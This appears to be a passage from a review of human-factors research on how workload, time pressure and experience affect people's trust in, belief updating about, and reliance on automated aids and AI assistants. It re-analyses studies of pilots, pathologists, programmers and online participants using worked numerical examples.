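*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, tested 17 Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Unlike Parasuraman's participants, who could not choose whether the computer watched the gauges, these pilots could decide when to use automation. They also rated their trust in it. Their simulation was based on the one Parasuraman used, with radio communications as a fourth task.

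Each pilot completed four trials of about five minutes and could hand any of the four tasks to the automation at any time. If performance on a task dropped below a threshold, an on-screen prompt also offered automation. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. Task difficulty rose and fell within each trial. The pilots rated their workload several times during a trial and filled in a 12-item questionnaire on trust at the end.

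Participants were more likely to accept automation when it was offered if their workload was higher. The average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed the prompts and 15.9 when they did not. Neither their trust nor their general tendency to trust machines significantly predicted whether they accepted.

This is a change in reliance, and several things could cause it without changing what the pilots believed about the automation. One is that a busy person is worse at doing a task herself, which can lower her self-confidence. Suppose a pilot's trust in the automation is 70 on a 100-point scale, and her self-confidence is 75 when she has little to do and 60 when she is busy. In Gao and Lee's model, her preference for the automation is her trust minus her self-confidence, so it rises from −5 to +10 even though her trust stays the same.

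The prompts appeared only when a pilot was already doing badly. A pilot who is falling behind on the fuel task has a high workload and also a good reason to accept help with that task. Ranes and colleagues interpret accepting help as a practical way to manage limited attention, which seems right. But they did not assign prompts at random to quiet and busy moments, so the result does not prove that workload itself made pilots more willing to accept.

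Pilots turned to automation without a prompt in 59 of 68 trials for the fuel task and 51 of 68 for the joystick task, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for the gauges. The fuel and joystick tasks need constant adjustment, so automating them saves the most effort. The differences in use are therefore weak evidence of how reliable the pilots thought the automation was at each task.

Reliability made no significant difference to how much the pilots used the automation. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have been good enough to be worth using. The pilots may also not have noticed the difference, because they spent about ten minutes in total with each version and divided their attention between four tasks. They gave no estimate of how often the automation was right, and the study reports no test of whether workload or reliability changed their trust ratings, so it cannot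 show whether their beliefs changed.

With only 17 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect of trust or of reliability. The pilots' trust ratings do not support the conclusion that workload made them trust the automation blindly, although their behavior alone might suggest it. They accepted more help under pressure and used a 70% reliable aid as much as a 90% reliable one.

### Does being busy change trust itself?

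Studies of trust under different workloads have found opposite effects. *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (Sato, Yamani and colleagues, 2019) builds on a 2018 experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues. In that experiment, when people's other tasks were more demanding, they reported less trust in an imperfect aid and seemed to look less at the gauges it helped them monitor.

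Sato and colleagues suspected that people had reported low trust because nothing bad happened to them when they performed poorly. They found that trust increased under high workload when the situation involved risk. Of the grounds for trust that Lee and See describe, the combination of workload and risk reliably affected only trust based on how well the system performs, not trust based on how it works or what its designers intended.

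The finding by Karpinsky and colleagues also fits poorly with the common assumption that people who distrust automation watch it more closely, as Muir and Moray's operators did. One possible reason is that people who distrust an aid may ignore its prompts to look at the gauges. If so, an operator's low opinion of the aid may last because she seldom looks at what it points out, and so misses evidence that could change her mind.

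To test whether workload affects learning, an experimenter has to vary both the workload and the aid's reliability, then compare how much reliability changes trust at each workload. Average trust alone does not show whether people learned less. Suppose that people with little else to do rate their trust in a 90% reliable aid at 80 and in a 60% reliable aid at 60. If busy people give ratings of 85 and 65, they trust both aids more but distinguish between them just as well. If they give ratings of 72 and 68, their average trust is unchanged, but they have learned much less about the difference between the aids.

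An unreliable system can also increase workload. Ranes and colleagues cite research in which people reported a higher workload as their trust in such a system fell, presumably because they had to check it or do its work themselves. So if busy people trust an aid less, the aid's poor performance may have made them busy. Telling whether workload lowers trust or a bad aid raises workload requires an experiment that sets the workload independently of the aid's performance.

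### Revising an estimate with little attention to spare

Even when an operator knows that the aid made an error, she may revise her estimate of its reliability less than she would with nothing else on her mind. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration*, published in August 2026 in the journal *Human Factors*, examines whether cognitive load, another name for workload, affects only some of the ways in which people update their trust.

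The learning models fitted to the ship data suggest how load could have a selective effect. Under the two-kernel rule, being busy might stop a person from comparing her slow and fast estimates, so she always answers with the slow one. She would then seem to ignore the aid's latest decision, but her answers would still follow its reliability in the long run.

Load could also have the opposite effect. If a busy person could no longer keep a long-run estimate in mind, she might judge the aid only by its last decision or two, and her answers would swing more. A single learning rate fitted to her answers would then be higher, even though she knew less about the aid's reliability. These are predictions from the models, and they show why one average learning rate is a poor summary of what load does.

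Experiments in which people learn probabilities while doing a second task give mixed evidence about whether load harms learning. In many of them, people see a few cards, predict rain or sunshine, and then find out whether they were right. Each card goes with one kind of weather more often than the other.

Foerde, Knowlton and Poldrack used such a task in *Modulation of competing memory systems by distraction* (2006). Their participants learned to predict the weather from cards, with or without a demanding second task. The second task did not make their predictions less accurate, but it did leave them able to report less about how the cards related to the weather. However, Newell, Lagnado and Shanks found in *Challenging the role of implicit processes in probabilistic category learning* (2007) that doing a memory task at the same time harmed people's learning from feedback.

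If the first result applies to automated aids, busy people could learn to rely on an aid as much as its reliability warrants, yet still be unable to say accurately how reliable it is. An experimenter who collected only their estimates would then conclude that learning had paused, even though their choices would show no pause. The second result is a reason not to assume that learning survives distraction in this way.

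Both experiments differ somewhat from the operator's situation. Participants had to learn what several cards meant, which is harder than keeping track of one aid's success rate, and the probabilities did not change partway through, as an aid's reliability can. The experiments mainly measured how accurately people made predictions and what they knew about the task, so the results do not show how much a busy person's learning rate falls.

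### Telling a missed error from a slow revision

Suppose an operator has a learning rate of 0.10 and estimates an aid's reliability at 90%. An error that she notices lowers her estimate by nine points. If she is busy and notices only a third of the errors, each error lowers her estimate by three points on average. A second operator, who starts from the same estimate, notices every error, but being busy has cut her learning rate to 0.033, so each error also lowers her estimate by about three points. An experimenter who looked only at the average change after an error could not tell the two operators apart.

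The first operator's estimate would fall by nine points after some errors and not at all after others, while the second operator's would fall by about three points after every error. This difference would be hard to detect in practice because a reliable aid makes few errors to examine and people's answers are noisy. In the small-drop group of the ship experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of about 11 points, which is larger than any of these changes.

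Asking people whether the aid's last decision was correct is easier, but frequent questions encourage them to watch the aid, which removes the inattention the experimenter wants to study. In Parasuraman and colleagues' other 1992 experiment, the automation occasionally behaved oddly, for example by letting the target drift slowly. The researchers asked participants to report such deviations after some blocks but not all, so that participants would not start looking for them.

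Participants reported 50% of the deviations when the computer ran the joystick task, 40% when it ran the gauges and 25% when it ran the fuel task. Each figure comes from only six people. The differences may reflect how visible the deviations were, since a pump that switches off late is less obvious than a drifting target. Participants could report deviations only at the end of a ten-minute block, so the results don't show whether they missed the unreported ones or noticed them and then forgot.

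The best-supported reason why a busy person's estimate of an aid's reliability might stop following its actual reliability is that they miss its failures. The gauge experiments show that people overlook many visible failures when they have other tasks and the automation usually copes without them. Because the experiments did not record eye movements, they do not establish whether people failed to look or looked without recognising the fault. There is much weaker evidence that workload impairs how people revise their estimate after noticing a failure. The Army pilots' greater acceptance of help is evidence only about reliance.

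If busy operators overlook an aid's errors, a clearer signal of each error should help, even during the busy period. If they see the errors but do not revise their estimates of its reliability, a clearer signal will do little, and designers would do better to show them a summary of the aid's recent performance once the work has eased.

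## Repeated use of an AI assistant: beliefs that mostly stay still

Many people now use one AI assistant for several kinds of work, and it may be much better at some of them than at others. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied how people's beliefs about such an assistant change as they use it. Their 240 participants did one task at a time and always found out whether the assistant had been right. Even so, most of their estimates of its reliability were the same as their previous ones.

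### Thirty answers in three tasks

The participants were American adults recruited online. They judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten trials of each task. The simulated assistant gave scripted answers, which were right 30% of the time for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks across participants and placed the assistant's errors at random within each task.

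Before each task, a participant estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to answer correctly on the next trial. On each trial, she chose to answer the question herself or let the AI answer. She then saw the AI's answer, the correct answer and her own answer if she had given one, so she learned how the AI had done even when she had not used it. Afterward, she gave a new estimate for the next trial, rated her confidence in herself and rated two statements about trusting and relying on the system.

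The researchers suggest that limited attention may help explain why people's beliefs changed so little, but they did not test this, since they varied neither workload nor the time available. They also used each level of AI accuracy in only one task, so a difference between the grammar and picture tasks could come from the AI's accuracy or from the task itself.

### What people carried from one task to the next

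People who finished one task with a high opinion of the AI tended to start the next with a high opinion too. For every ten points higher their final estimate was, their next starting estimate was three points higher in the main analysis and about four points higher in a simpler one.

Part of this link may exist only because some people are more optimistic about AI than others. People's starting estimates were about eight points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of general tendency to trust automation. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person's estimates with that person's own average, the carryover fell to only 0.4 points for every ten.

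That comparison probably understates the carryover, though. Suppose a participant starts the second task with an unusually high estimate. Her reports move little, so she will probably finish it high as well. If she then starts the third task at her normal level, her starting estimate has fallen just after her finishing estimate rose, which hides any real carryover.

The order of the tasks provides better evidence because the researchers, not the participants, chose it. People started a task about 0.9 points higher for every ten points of additional AI accuracy in the previous one. Someone who did travel planning after the picture questions would therefore start about five points higher than someone who did it after the grammar task. People carried over some of what they had seen, but the effect was small given that the AI's accuracy on the picture and grammar tasks differed by 60 points.

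Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational response, which is debatable because a system's performance at one kind of work can be evidence about its performance at another. The participants knew they were using the same assistant throughout, and nobody told them that its accuracy in one task was unrelated to its accuracy in the next.

### Beliefs and delegation

People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was reliable, and less often when they were confident in themselves. In an analysis that included both ratings, rating the AI's reliability ten points higher was associated with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and rating self-confidence ten points higher was associated with about 14% lower odds. This fits the idea in Gao and Lee's model that people weigh their trust in a system against their confidence in themselves.

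The link is weak, however. If a participant is equally likely to answer herself or delegate, a five-point increase in her estimate would raise her chance of delegating from 50% to only about 52%.

### Half the expected change

The researchers compared people's estimates with those of a beta-binomial model, which counts all outcomes equally, to judge whether people changed their estimates enough. The model requires a measure of how firmly each person held their starting belief, so before each task the researchers asked each person what they would think of the AI after one correct answer and after one error.

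Suppose she starts at 50 and says she would move to 60 after a correct answer and to 40 after an error. A person who had already seen the AI make four decisions, two of them correct, would react the same way. The model therefore gives her starting belief the same weight as four observed decisions.

People's estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as much as the model predicted, even though the model's predictions were based partly on participants' own forecasts of how they would react. Those forecasts were usable in only 440 of the 720 combinations of person and task. For another 216, the researchers assumed that the starting belief had the same weight as ten decisions. Using five or 20 instead hardly changed the result.

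### Whether a report moves, and how far

Four months after their earlier paper, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) published *The Belief Update Gate*, a reanalysis of the 7,200 reports. They found that 67.3% of the changes in belief were exactly zero and 76.4% were smaller than five points. Among the reports they could compare with models, the average change was 4.0 points, including zeros. Only a third of those reports showed any change, so those changes must have averaged about 12 points.

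An average response of one half can therefore arise in two very different ways. The table shows a made-up example in which the AI gives two correct answers and then two wrong ones. For simplicity, the benchmark change is always ten points.

| The AI's answer | Change the benchmark calls for | Reports that always move halfway | Reports that move fully or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +10 | +5 | 0 |
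| Correct | +10 | +5 | +10 |
| Wrong | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| Wrong | −10 | −5 | −10 |

A line fitted to either set of reports has a slope of 0.5 against the benchmark, so an analyst cannot distinguish the two sets by their overall slope. If the analyst leaves out the reports that did not move, the slope stays at 0.5 for the set in which every report moves halfway, but rises to 1 for the other set.

Biswas and colleagues did much the same with the real data, leaving out unchanged reports in stages.

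| Reports included | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 0.494 | 0.405 to 0.586 |
| Without the ten-trial sequences that a no-change model fitted best | 0.682 | 0.590 to 0.792 |
| Only sequences with at least two changes | 0.719 | 0.617 to 0.835 |
| Only the reports that changed | 0.949 | 0.831 to 1.081 |

The small average response was therefore mostly a mixture of reports that did not change and reports that changed by about as much as the benchmark. If the two thirds of reports that did not change had been a random subset, the overall slope would have been about 0.31, a third of 0.949. The actual slope was higher, probably because people tended to change their reports when the evidence warranted a larger change.

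### What made a report move

The researchers tested this by analysing separately whether a report changed and, if so, by how much. Economists had already used such two-part models to study beliefs.

People were more likely to change their reported estimate of the AI's reliability when the outcome was far from what they expected. In the fitted model, for someone who put the AI's reliability at 90%, the odds of a change were about 2.9 times as high after an error as after a correct answer. If that person had a 25% chance of changing the estimate after a correct answer, the chance after an error would be about 49%.

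When people changed their reported estimate, the new estimate was about 19 points higher after a correct answer than after an error, given the same previous estimate. Under the delta rule, this difference would correspond to a learning rate of 0.19. Including the unchanged reports would make the rate much lower, so a single rate fitted to all the data would describe neither kind of report.

Reports also moved less often when the previous estimate was high, and more often when the participant's own answer had been correct. Even allowing for the size of the surprise, reports moved slightly less often after the AI's successes than after its errors. They moved about as often after participants had delegated to the AI (30%) as after they had answered for themselves (33%).

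Participants' AI literacy, enjoyment of thinking, general trust in automation, self-confidence and accuracy at the task did not significantly predict which ten-trial sequences would be best fit by a no-change model, in which reports stay flat. But the tendency to give flat reports was fairly consistent across tasks for each person. The no-change model fit best in all three tasks for 17.5% of people and in none for 52.1%. If such sequences had been spread among people by chance, only about 3% would have had them in all three tasks.

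Some participants never changed their report during a task or from one trial to the next in any of the three. The evidence they saw was about as surprising as everyone else's, with outcomes differing from their estimates by an average of 44 points. They also had about as much to learn, since their starting estimates were off by an average of 29.5 points, compared with 30.5 for everyone else. Their error was the same at the end, while everyone else's fell to 21.1 points.

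### Eighteen models of ten reports

The researchers also fitted 18 models to each person's reports in each task, leaving out 64 of the 720 sequences because they had no usable benchmark. Thirteen models start from the person's opening estimate and predict all ten later reports from the AI's successes and errors. The other five predict each change using the person's actual previous report, which is easier because prediction errors don't carry over from one trial to the next.

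Among the 13 models that predict the whole sequence, the no-change model was best for 35.5% of sequences. A delta rule with separate learning rates for successes and errors was next, at 26.1%. The ordinary Bayesian model was best for fewer than 1%. Several models in which people round their answers, hold on to old ones or respond only to large surprises were each best for about 4% or 5%.

In a comparison of all 18 models, the no-change model still came first, with 34.0%. A two-rate model came second, with 15.4%. In this model, a person responds to the evidence at one rate up to a certain trial and at another rate afterward. That could describe someone who learns for a few trials and then stops, or equally someone who starts slowly and responds more later.

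Ten reports are too few to identify how a particular person learns. To check this, Biswas and colleagues generated artificial reports from known models and tested whether their method could identify which model had produced them. It was right 60% of the time for the no-change model, 48% for a model that responds only to large enough evidence, and 40% for the model with separate rates for successes and errors. For the other four models they report, it was right at most 16% of the time. The share of no-change sequences is therefore useful for describing the reports, but not for counting people who failed to learn. Similar caution applies to the no-updating participants in the ship task.

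### Why a flat report is weak evidence of a pause

These reports fit the idea of a learning pause only superficially. Feedback appeared on the screen after every trial, and two thirds of the reports did not change in response. But the researchers observed only what people reported, so they did not know what people believed or whether they had paid attention to the feedback.

A belief can change steadily while the reports move in jumps. Suppose a participant starts at 60, sees the four outcomes in the made-up example, and always moves her belief by half the benchmark amount. Her belief goes to 65, 70, 65 and back to 60. If she changes her report only when it is ten points away from her belief, she will report 60, 70, 70 and 60. Her reports then change by exactly the amounts in the last column of the table.

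Among the reports that changed, her slope would be 1, even though she was learning at half the expected speed throughout. Leaving out the unchanged reports removes the times when her belief changed but her report did not, and it counts two small changes in belief as one large change after a single outcome. Biswas and colleagues therefore caution against reading the slope of 0.949 as evidence that people learn almost perfectly once they do respond.

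Looking only at larger movements has a similar effect. Among reports that moved by at least five points, the difference between a correct answer and an error rose from 19 points to 23. An analyst could make people look even more responsive by raising the cutoff further, without learning anything new about them.

Rounding could also produce many unchanged reports. The researchers fitted a model in which people combine all the evidence but round the result before reporting it. In this model, 67.2% of reports stay the same, compared with 66.7% of the actual reports in the same sequences. The ordinary Bayesian model, which has no rounding, produces only 4.9%. The rounding model's close match does not prove that people were rounding, because the model can also give the evidence little or no weight. Some of its unchanged reports may therefore come from beliefs that hardly move.

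People may also have grown tired of the questions. They gave four ratings after each trial, or 120 over the session, plus the ratings before each task. About 37% of reports changed in the first three trials of a task, compared with 29% to 33% later. Fatigue could contribute to this decline, but reports could also change less often because each new outcome matters less once a person has seen more of them.

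However, fatigue within a task cannot explain most of the unchanged reports, because 63% of them stayed the same after the first outcome. "Pause" is also a doubtful description, since many of these reports did not change even at the start, when one outcome should have had its largest effect.

How often people change their reports can depend heavily on how much effort it takes to answer, as Forsgren and colleagues showed with their two sliders. They estimated that changing answers too seldom accounted for about 13% to 14% of people's error with the more laborious slider and 5% to 6% with the easier one, so most of the error had other causes. After the task, about 35 of their 60 participants could draw the back-and-forth pattern the probability had followed, although they had trouble with its size and timing. Questions at the end can therefore reveal some learning that a series of reports does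 not show clearly.

The people in the AI experiment who never changed their answers are harder to explain away. If their beliefs had followed the AI's accuracy, small changes should have added up over ten trials, and anyone who reported their belief even roughly should eventually have given a different answer. Some of them probably failed to learn. Others may have treated the question as a formality and repeated an answer they no longer believed. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two groups.

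### What a workload experiment would have to compare

These participants had no second task, and their reports still did not change. Trust ratings also stayed flat in Holland and Neyedli's experiment. Both results are a reason to compare busy people with others who do the same task without extra work.

The comparison should cover both how often reports change and how far. Suppose 33% of reports change without extra work and 20% change with it, but the average size of those changes stays the same. The average change across all reports would fall by about 40% because busy people responded to fewer outcomes or reported their responses less often. An analyst who looked only at that average might conclude that they gave every outcome less weight.

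Testing the same people with and without the extra work would also help. Some people's reports stay flat in task after task, and in a small experiment more of these people could easily end up in the busy group by chance, which would make their habit look like an effect of workload.

Biswas and colleagues propose experiments to find out what the unchanged reports mean. These would vary how noticeable the feedback is, what people gain from reporting accurately, and how they enter their answers. They also suggest showing people a running summary of the AI's performance. If busy people begin to report small changes once they are paid for accuracy, they had been learning something that their unchanged reports didn't show.

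## Time pressure and reliance on AI advice

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests can give misleading results if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Counting the cells is more accurate but takes too long, so they usually judge by eye. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this task to test whether people give AI advice more weight when they have little time.

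### Ten seconds per image

The 28 participants all worked in pathology, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They first estimated the tumour percentage in 20 images without help. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, ten of the images had a ten-second countdown each, and the other ten had no time limit.

The AI was a working image-recognition program that found the cells in an image, labelled each one as tumour or not, and calculated a percentage. The researchers trained it on one collection of breast cancer images but took the test images from three collections, including one of colorectal cancer. The program was very accurate on about half of the test images and made substantial errors on the rest. The participants therefore saw the kind of errors that a program makes in practice when images differ from its training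 data.

To measure reliance, the researchers used a version of the *weight of advice*, which shows how far a person moves from her own first estimate towards the advice. The simplest version is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI's estimate is 40%, and her final estimate is 30%. She has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 20% and 1 if she had adopted the AI's figure.

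The average weight was 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues calculated these averages with a variant that always lies between 0 and 1:

weight = |final − first| / (|final − AI's| + |final − first|)

This also gives 0.5 in the example, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the AI's estimate or away from it. If her final estimate were 10%, further from the AI's 40% than before, the simple formula would give −0.5 and the variant would give 0.25.

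That could inflate the results, because people's estimates vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose the pathologist ignores the AI, and her second estimate is equally often six points above and six points below her first. The variant gives her an average weight of 0.24. If hurrying doubles the variation to 12 points, her average weight rises to 0.44, although she still ignores the advice. The simple formula would give an average of zero in both cases.

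The researchers also took direction into account by modelling each final estimate as a weighted combination of the person's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with one. This agrees with the first result, but noise could affect it too. The AI's estimate can help predict a person's second estimate even if she ignores it, because both depend on how many tumour cells are in the image. The experiment had no comparison group that judged the images twice without the AI, which would have shown how large this effect was.

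### Whether the advice helped

The table shows how far the estimates were from the true figure on average, in percentage points.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 | 12.2 |

People were significantly more accurate with the AI. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, since everyone used the AI in the second round. The AI seems to have helped more when people were hurried (3.1 points) than when they were not (1.8 points), but that difference was not statistically significant.

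A smaller average error does not guarantee better decisions. One kind of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an error that puts the estimate on the wrong side of that threshold matters more than an error of the same size that doesn't. In 67 of the 560 judgements with AI, people changed their first view of whether the sample met the threshold to match the AI's. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38.

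Participants abandoned a correct judgement 19 times with the time limit and 19 times without it. In those cases, the average error was 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes such mistakes more severe rather than more frequent. But with only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, the difference in severity could easily be due to chance.

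### One hour or four

*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examines time pressure in programming, where people rarely accept or reject a single piece of advice. The researchers recruited 40 freelance developers to build a small web application, such as a timer for work breaks, with any AI tools they liked. They gave half of the developers one hour and the other half four hours.

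The researchers recorded each developer's screen, keystrokes and mouse actions, and used language models to turn the recording into a list of steps. For every step that involved AI, a model wrote out the steps a typical person would have needed without it. The *offloading score* is the proportion of steps that the AI saved. A developer who took 150 steps but would have needed 250 without AI scores (250 − 150)/250, or 0.40.

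The average score was 0.451 for developers with one hour and 0.308 for those with four (p = 0.018). The paper's abstract reports this as a 43% increase, but the difference between these averages is about 46%. Developers with one hour reused the AI's output directly in 26% of the interactions labelled by the researchers and rejected it in 16%. Those with four hours reused it directly in 12% and rejected it in 23%.

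Part of the difference in scores may come from work that did not involve AI. The two groups averaged 17 and 18 AI-assisted steps, but the developers with four hours took 157 steps by hand and the others took 132. Suppose the AI saves two developers 100 steps each. If one takes 150 steps in total, she scores 0.40. If the other spends longer on testing and takes 176, she scores 0.36.

The study was also designed to test the score rather than the effect of time pressure. Earlier studies had found that hurried people rely more on AI, so Padmakumar and colleagues expected the same and took the higher scores as a sign that their measure worked. The groups did not differ significantly on other measures, including the share of code that came from the AI and how mentally demanding the developers found the task.

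Earlier findings don't consistently support this expectation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on an automated aid under time pressure, and another, by Rieger and Manzey, in which they depended on it less. One possible reason is that using advice also takes time. A short deadline may stop people from checking advice they can accept at a glance, but it may also lead them to skip advice they would have to read and compare with their own view.

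### Relying more without thinking better of the tool

Greater reliance does not show that a person thinks the tool is more reliable. The Army pilots who accepted more help when they were busy may have had the same opinion of the automation throughout, and so may the pathologists and developers.

A pathologist who knows that she is less accurate in a hurry has good reason to give the AI more weight, even if her opinion of it is unchanged. If her errors and the AI's are independent and neither of them tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the AI a weight of:

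(her typical error)² / ((her typical error)² + (the AI's typical error)²)

If the AI's typical error is 13.6 points, the same as the average pathologist's without a time limit, the best weight on its advice is 0.50. When hurrying raises the pathologist's typical error to 15.3 points, as it did on average in the experiment, the best weight rises to 0.56. If the AI's typical error is 10 points instead, the best weight rises from 0.65 to 0.70. Rosbach and colleagues also measured an increase of about 0.06. The pathologists could have increased their reliance by that much without changing their minds about the AI, though this does not prove that they reasoned in this way.

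The experiment gives some support to the idea that self-confidence affects how much people rely on AI advice. Participants gave the advice less weight when they were more confident in their first estimate, and more experienced participants gave it less weight in general. Participants gave it more weight when they were confident in their final, AI-assisted estimate. Confidence in the AI's help may have increased their reliance, or agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident.

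In the survey after the programming task, some developers gave reasons for relying on AI that had little to do with its reliability. One group had high offloading scores but knew little about how their program worked. Four of the group's seven survey responses came from people who knew how to do the work themselves but used the AI out of habit or to finish faster.

The developers' trust also did not explain how much they relied on AI (its correlation with the offloading score was −0.07). However, 35 of the 40 developers rated their trust at four or five out of five, so the ratings varied too little to reveal much of a relationship. The ratings also measured how much the developers trusted the AI's output rather than how often they expected it to be correct.

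### An adviser or a trigger

Time pressure could also increase the influence of advice by changing how people reach a decision. Psychologists often model a decision as a race between the possible answers. Evidence for each answer builds up until one reaches a threshold, and the person gives that answer. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* explains that a higher threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate. An answer can also start closer to its threshold, which makes it more likely to be chosen before the person has considered the case.

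Luke Strickland and Shayne Loft, two of the researchers behind the ship-classification experiments, had earlier helped apply such a model to automated advice. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) asked people in a simulated air traffic control task to detect aircraft on course for a conflict. People did the task both with an automated aid, which was 75% or 95% reliable, and without it.

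In this model, the aid's recommendation can change how the person weighs what she sees on the radar. It can also count as evidence itself and produce the response with little help from the radar. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* explains that advice can enter such a model by speeding up the accumulation of evidence for one answer or slowing it down for another.

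Suppose two aircraft are in conflict, and a controller answers when the evidence for either answer reaches 100 units. Evidence from the radar builds up at 20 units a second for "conflict" and 15 for "no conflict", so she answers correctly after five seconds. Then suppose the aid wrongly recommends "no conflict". If this only slows the evidence for "conflict" to 16 units a second, she still answers correctly, but after 6.25 seconds. If the recommendation instead adds 15 units a second to the evidence for "no conflict", that answer reaches 100 after about 3.3 seconds, and she answers incorrectly.

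The experiment found both effects. People made more errors when the aid was wrong than when they worked without one, and when they answered correctly despite its wrong advice, they took longer. According to the fitted model, they used the 75% reliable aid mainly as an adviser, while the 95% reliable aid's recommendations directly influenced their decisions. People whose decisions depended more directly on the advice also tended to trust the aid more. Beliefs about an aid and reliance on it can therefore change together, at least when reliability differs this much.

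But the model also shows how a deadline alone could increase reliance on the aid. Suppose the wrong advice gives "no conflict" a head start of 20 units and has no other effect. With a threshold of 100, "conflict" still wins, reaching the threshold in 5 seconds against 5.3 for "no conflict". If the controller lowers her threshold to 60 because she has to answer sooner, "no conflict" wins, in 2.7 seconds against 3. She follows the advice in the second case only because she has collected less evidence of her own; the head start and her opinion of the aid are the same in both. Testing this prediction would require an experiment that varies the time limit.

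### What would show a change in belief

To find out why people rely more on an AI under time pressure, an experimenter has to ask them to estimate both the probability that the AI's next answer will be right and the probability that their own would be. The table shows what to expect if only one factor changes.

| Reason for relying more | Estimate of the AI's reliability | Estimate of her own accuracy | Reliance when she has time again |
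|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the AI is more reliable | Rises | Stays the same | Stays higher |
| She thinks she is less accurate in a hurry | Stays the same | Falls | Returns to normal |
| She answers before collecting much evidence | Stays the same | Stays the same | Returns to normal |

In the pathology task, the researchers would first have to define a right answer, such as an estimate within ten points of the true figure. They would also have to measure each person's actual accuracy under the time limit, since someone who becomes less accurate without realising it may rely on the AI too little.

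Trust ratings are a poor substitute for these estimates. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found only a weak link between people's trust in a navigation aid and how often they followed its advice. They also describe a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which people who trusted automation more did not depend on it significantly more. Changing an aid's reliability affected trust more than twice as much as it affected dependence.

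Even with the right questions, an experiment can detect a pause in learning only if people have something to learn. The AI in the pathology experiment was better on some images than on others, but the researchers did not change its reliability partway through, so a participant whose estimate of its reliability stayed the same could have been correct. The pathology and programming experiments therefore provide evidence that reliance changed, but not that people stopped learning.

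### More information in less time

Designers often try to help people use advice better by making a system more transparent. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which transparency made people working with automation faster and much more accurate. But people in a hurry have less time to read the extra information.

Tatasciore and Loft tested whether transparency could make up for a lack of time. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to choose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission, and could accept or reject an aid's recommendation. With less time, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy and raised trust in the aid, but did not reduce the harm done by time pressure.

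The extra information may still have helped hurried people. Suppose that, with little transparency, people make the right choice 80% of the time when they have 25 seconds and 70% when they have 12. If more transparency raises these figures to 86% and 76%, it helps hurried people as much as everyone else, but their accuracy is still ten percentage points lower. A designer who wants to undo the effect of the deadline would need information that helps hurried people more than others.

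Detailed explanations are unlikely to do that, because reading them takes up a larger share of the available time when the deadline is short. An explanation that takes five seconds to read uses a fifth of the time for a 25-second decision and more than 40% for a 12-second one, so it has to be more useful to be worth reading under the shorter deadline.

People can avoid that problem if they learn about the system before they need its advice. Pharmer and colleagues tried this in a simulation where students steered a ship to avoid a collision. An aid advised them to turn left or right, and they then had eight seconds to act. When a turn was necessary, the aid was correct in 28 of 32 cases. In the first experiment, the instructions explained which factors the aid used, including the navigation rule that favours turning right to pass behind the other ship. Students followed the aid's advice more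 often and steered more safely than people in an earlier study.

The explanation may not have caused the whole effect, because the researchers had also changed the aid. The earlier version did not account for the navigation rule, and people followed 89% of its recommendations to turn right but only 63% of those to turn left. Students may find the new aid's advice more acceptable because it takes the rule into account, even without an explanation. A fairer test would give everyone the new aid and explain it to only half of them.

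In the second experiment, half of the students saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation, and half did not. The confidence ratings brought no benefit. Similarly, in the study of people watching for a hostile ship, displaying more of the aid's reasoning did not change their accuracy.

Confidence ratings help only if they pick out the cases in which the aid is more likely to be wrong, and if people can correct the errors in those cases. Suppose an aid gives advice on 32 cases and is right in 28. It rates its confidence as high in 24 cases, and is right in 23 of them. It rates its confidence as low in the other eight, and is right in five. Someone who checks only the eight low-rated cases can catch three of the four errors. If the aid were right in seven of every eight cases whatever its rating, the ratings wouldn't help her find the errors. Even good ratings are of little use to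 a person who can't judge the difficult cases better than the aid can.

In the ship task, the aid made more errors on difficult problems, and students followed its advice less on them. Pharmer and colleagues had expected the opposite, since people need more help with hard problems. They suggest that the errors lowered the students' trust. If the students had already noticed that the aid was worse at hard problems, a confidence rating that mainly reflected difficulty would have given them little new information.

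The pathologists' screen also showed which cells the AI had detected and gave example images to explain its reasoning. Even so, they gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the truth than their own first estimate, compared with 0.74 when it was closer. This suggests that they could partly tell good advice from bad, although the explanations may not have been the reason. Some of the gap would also appear without any help from the AI, because a person whose first estimate was unusually poor tends to do better the second time.

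### Estimates that go out of date

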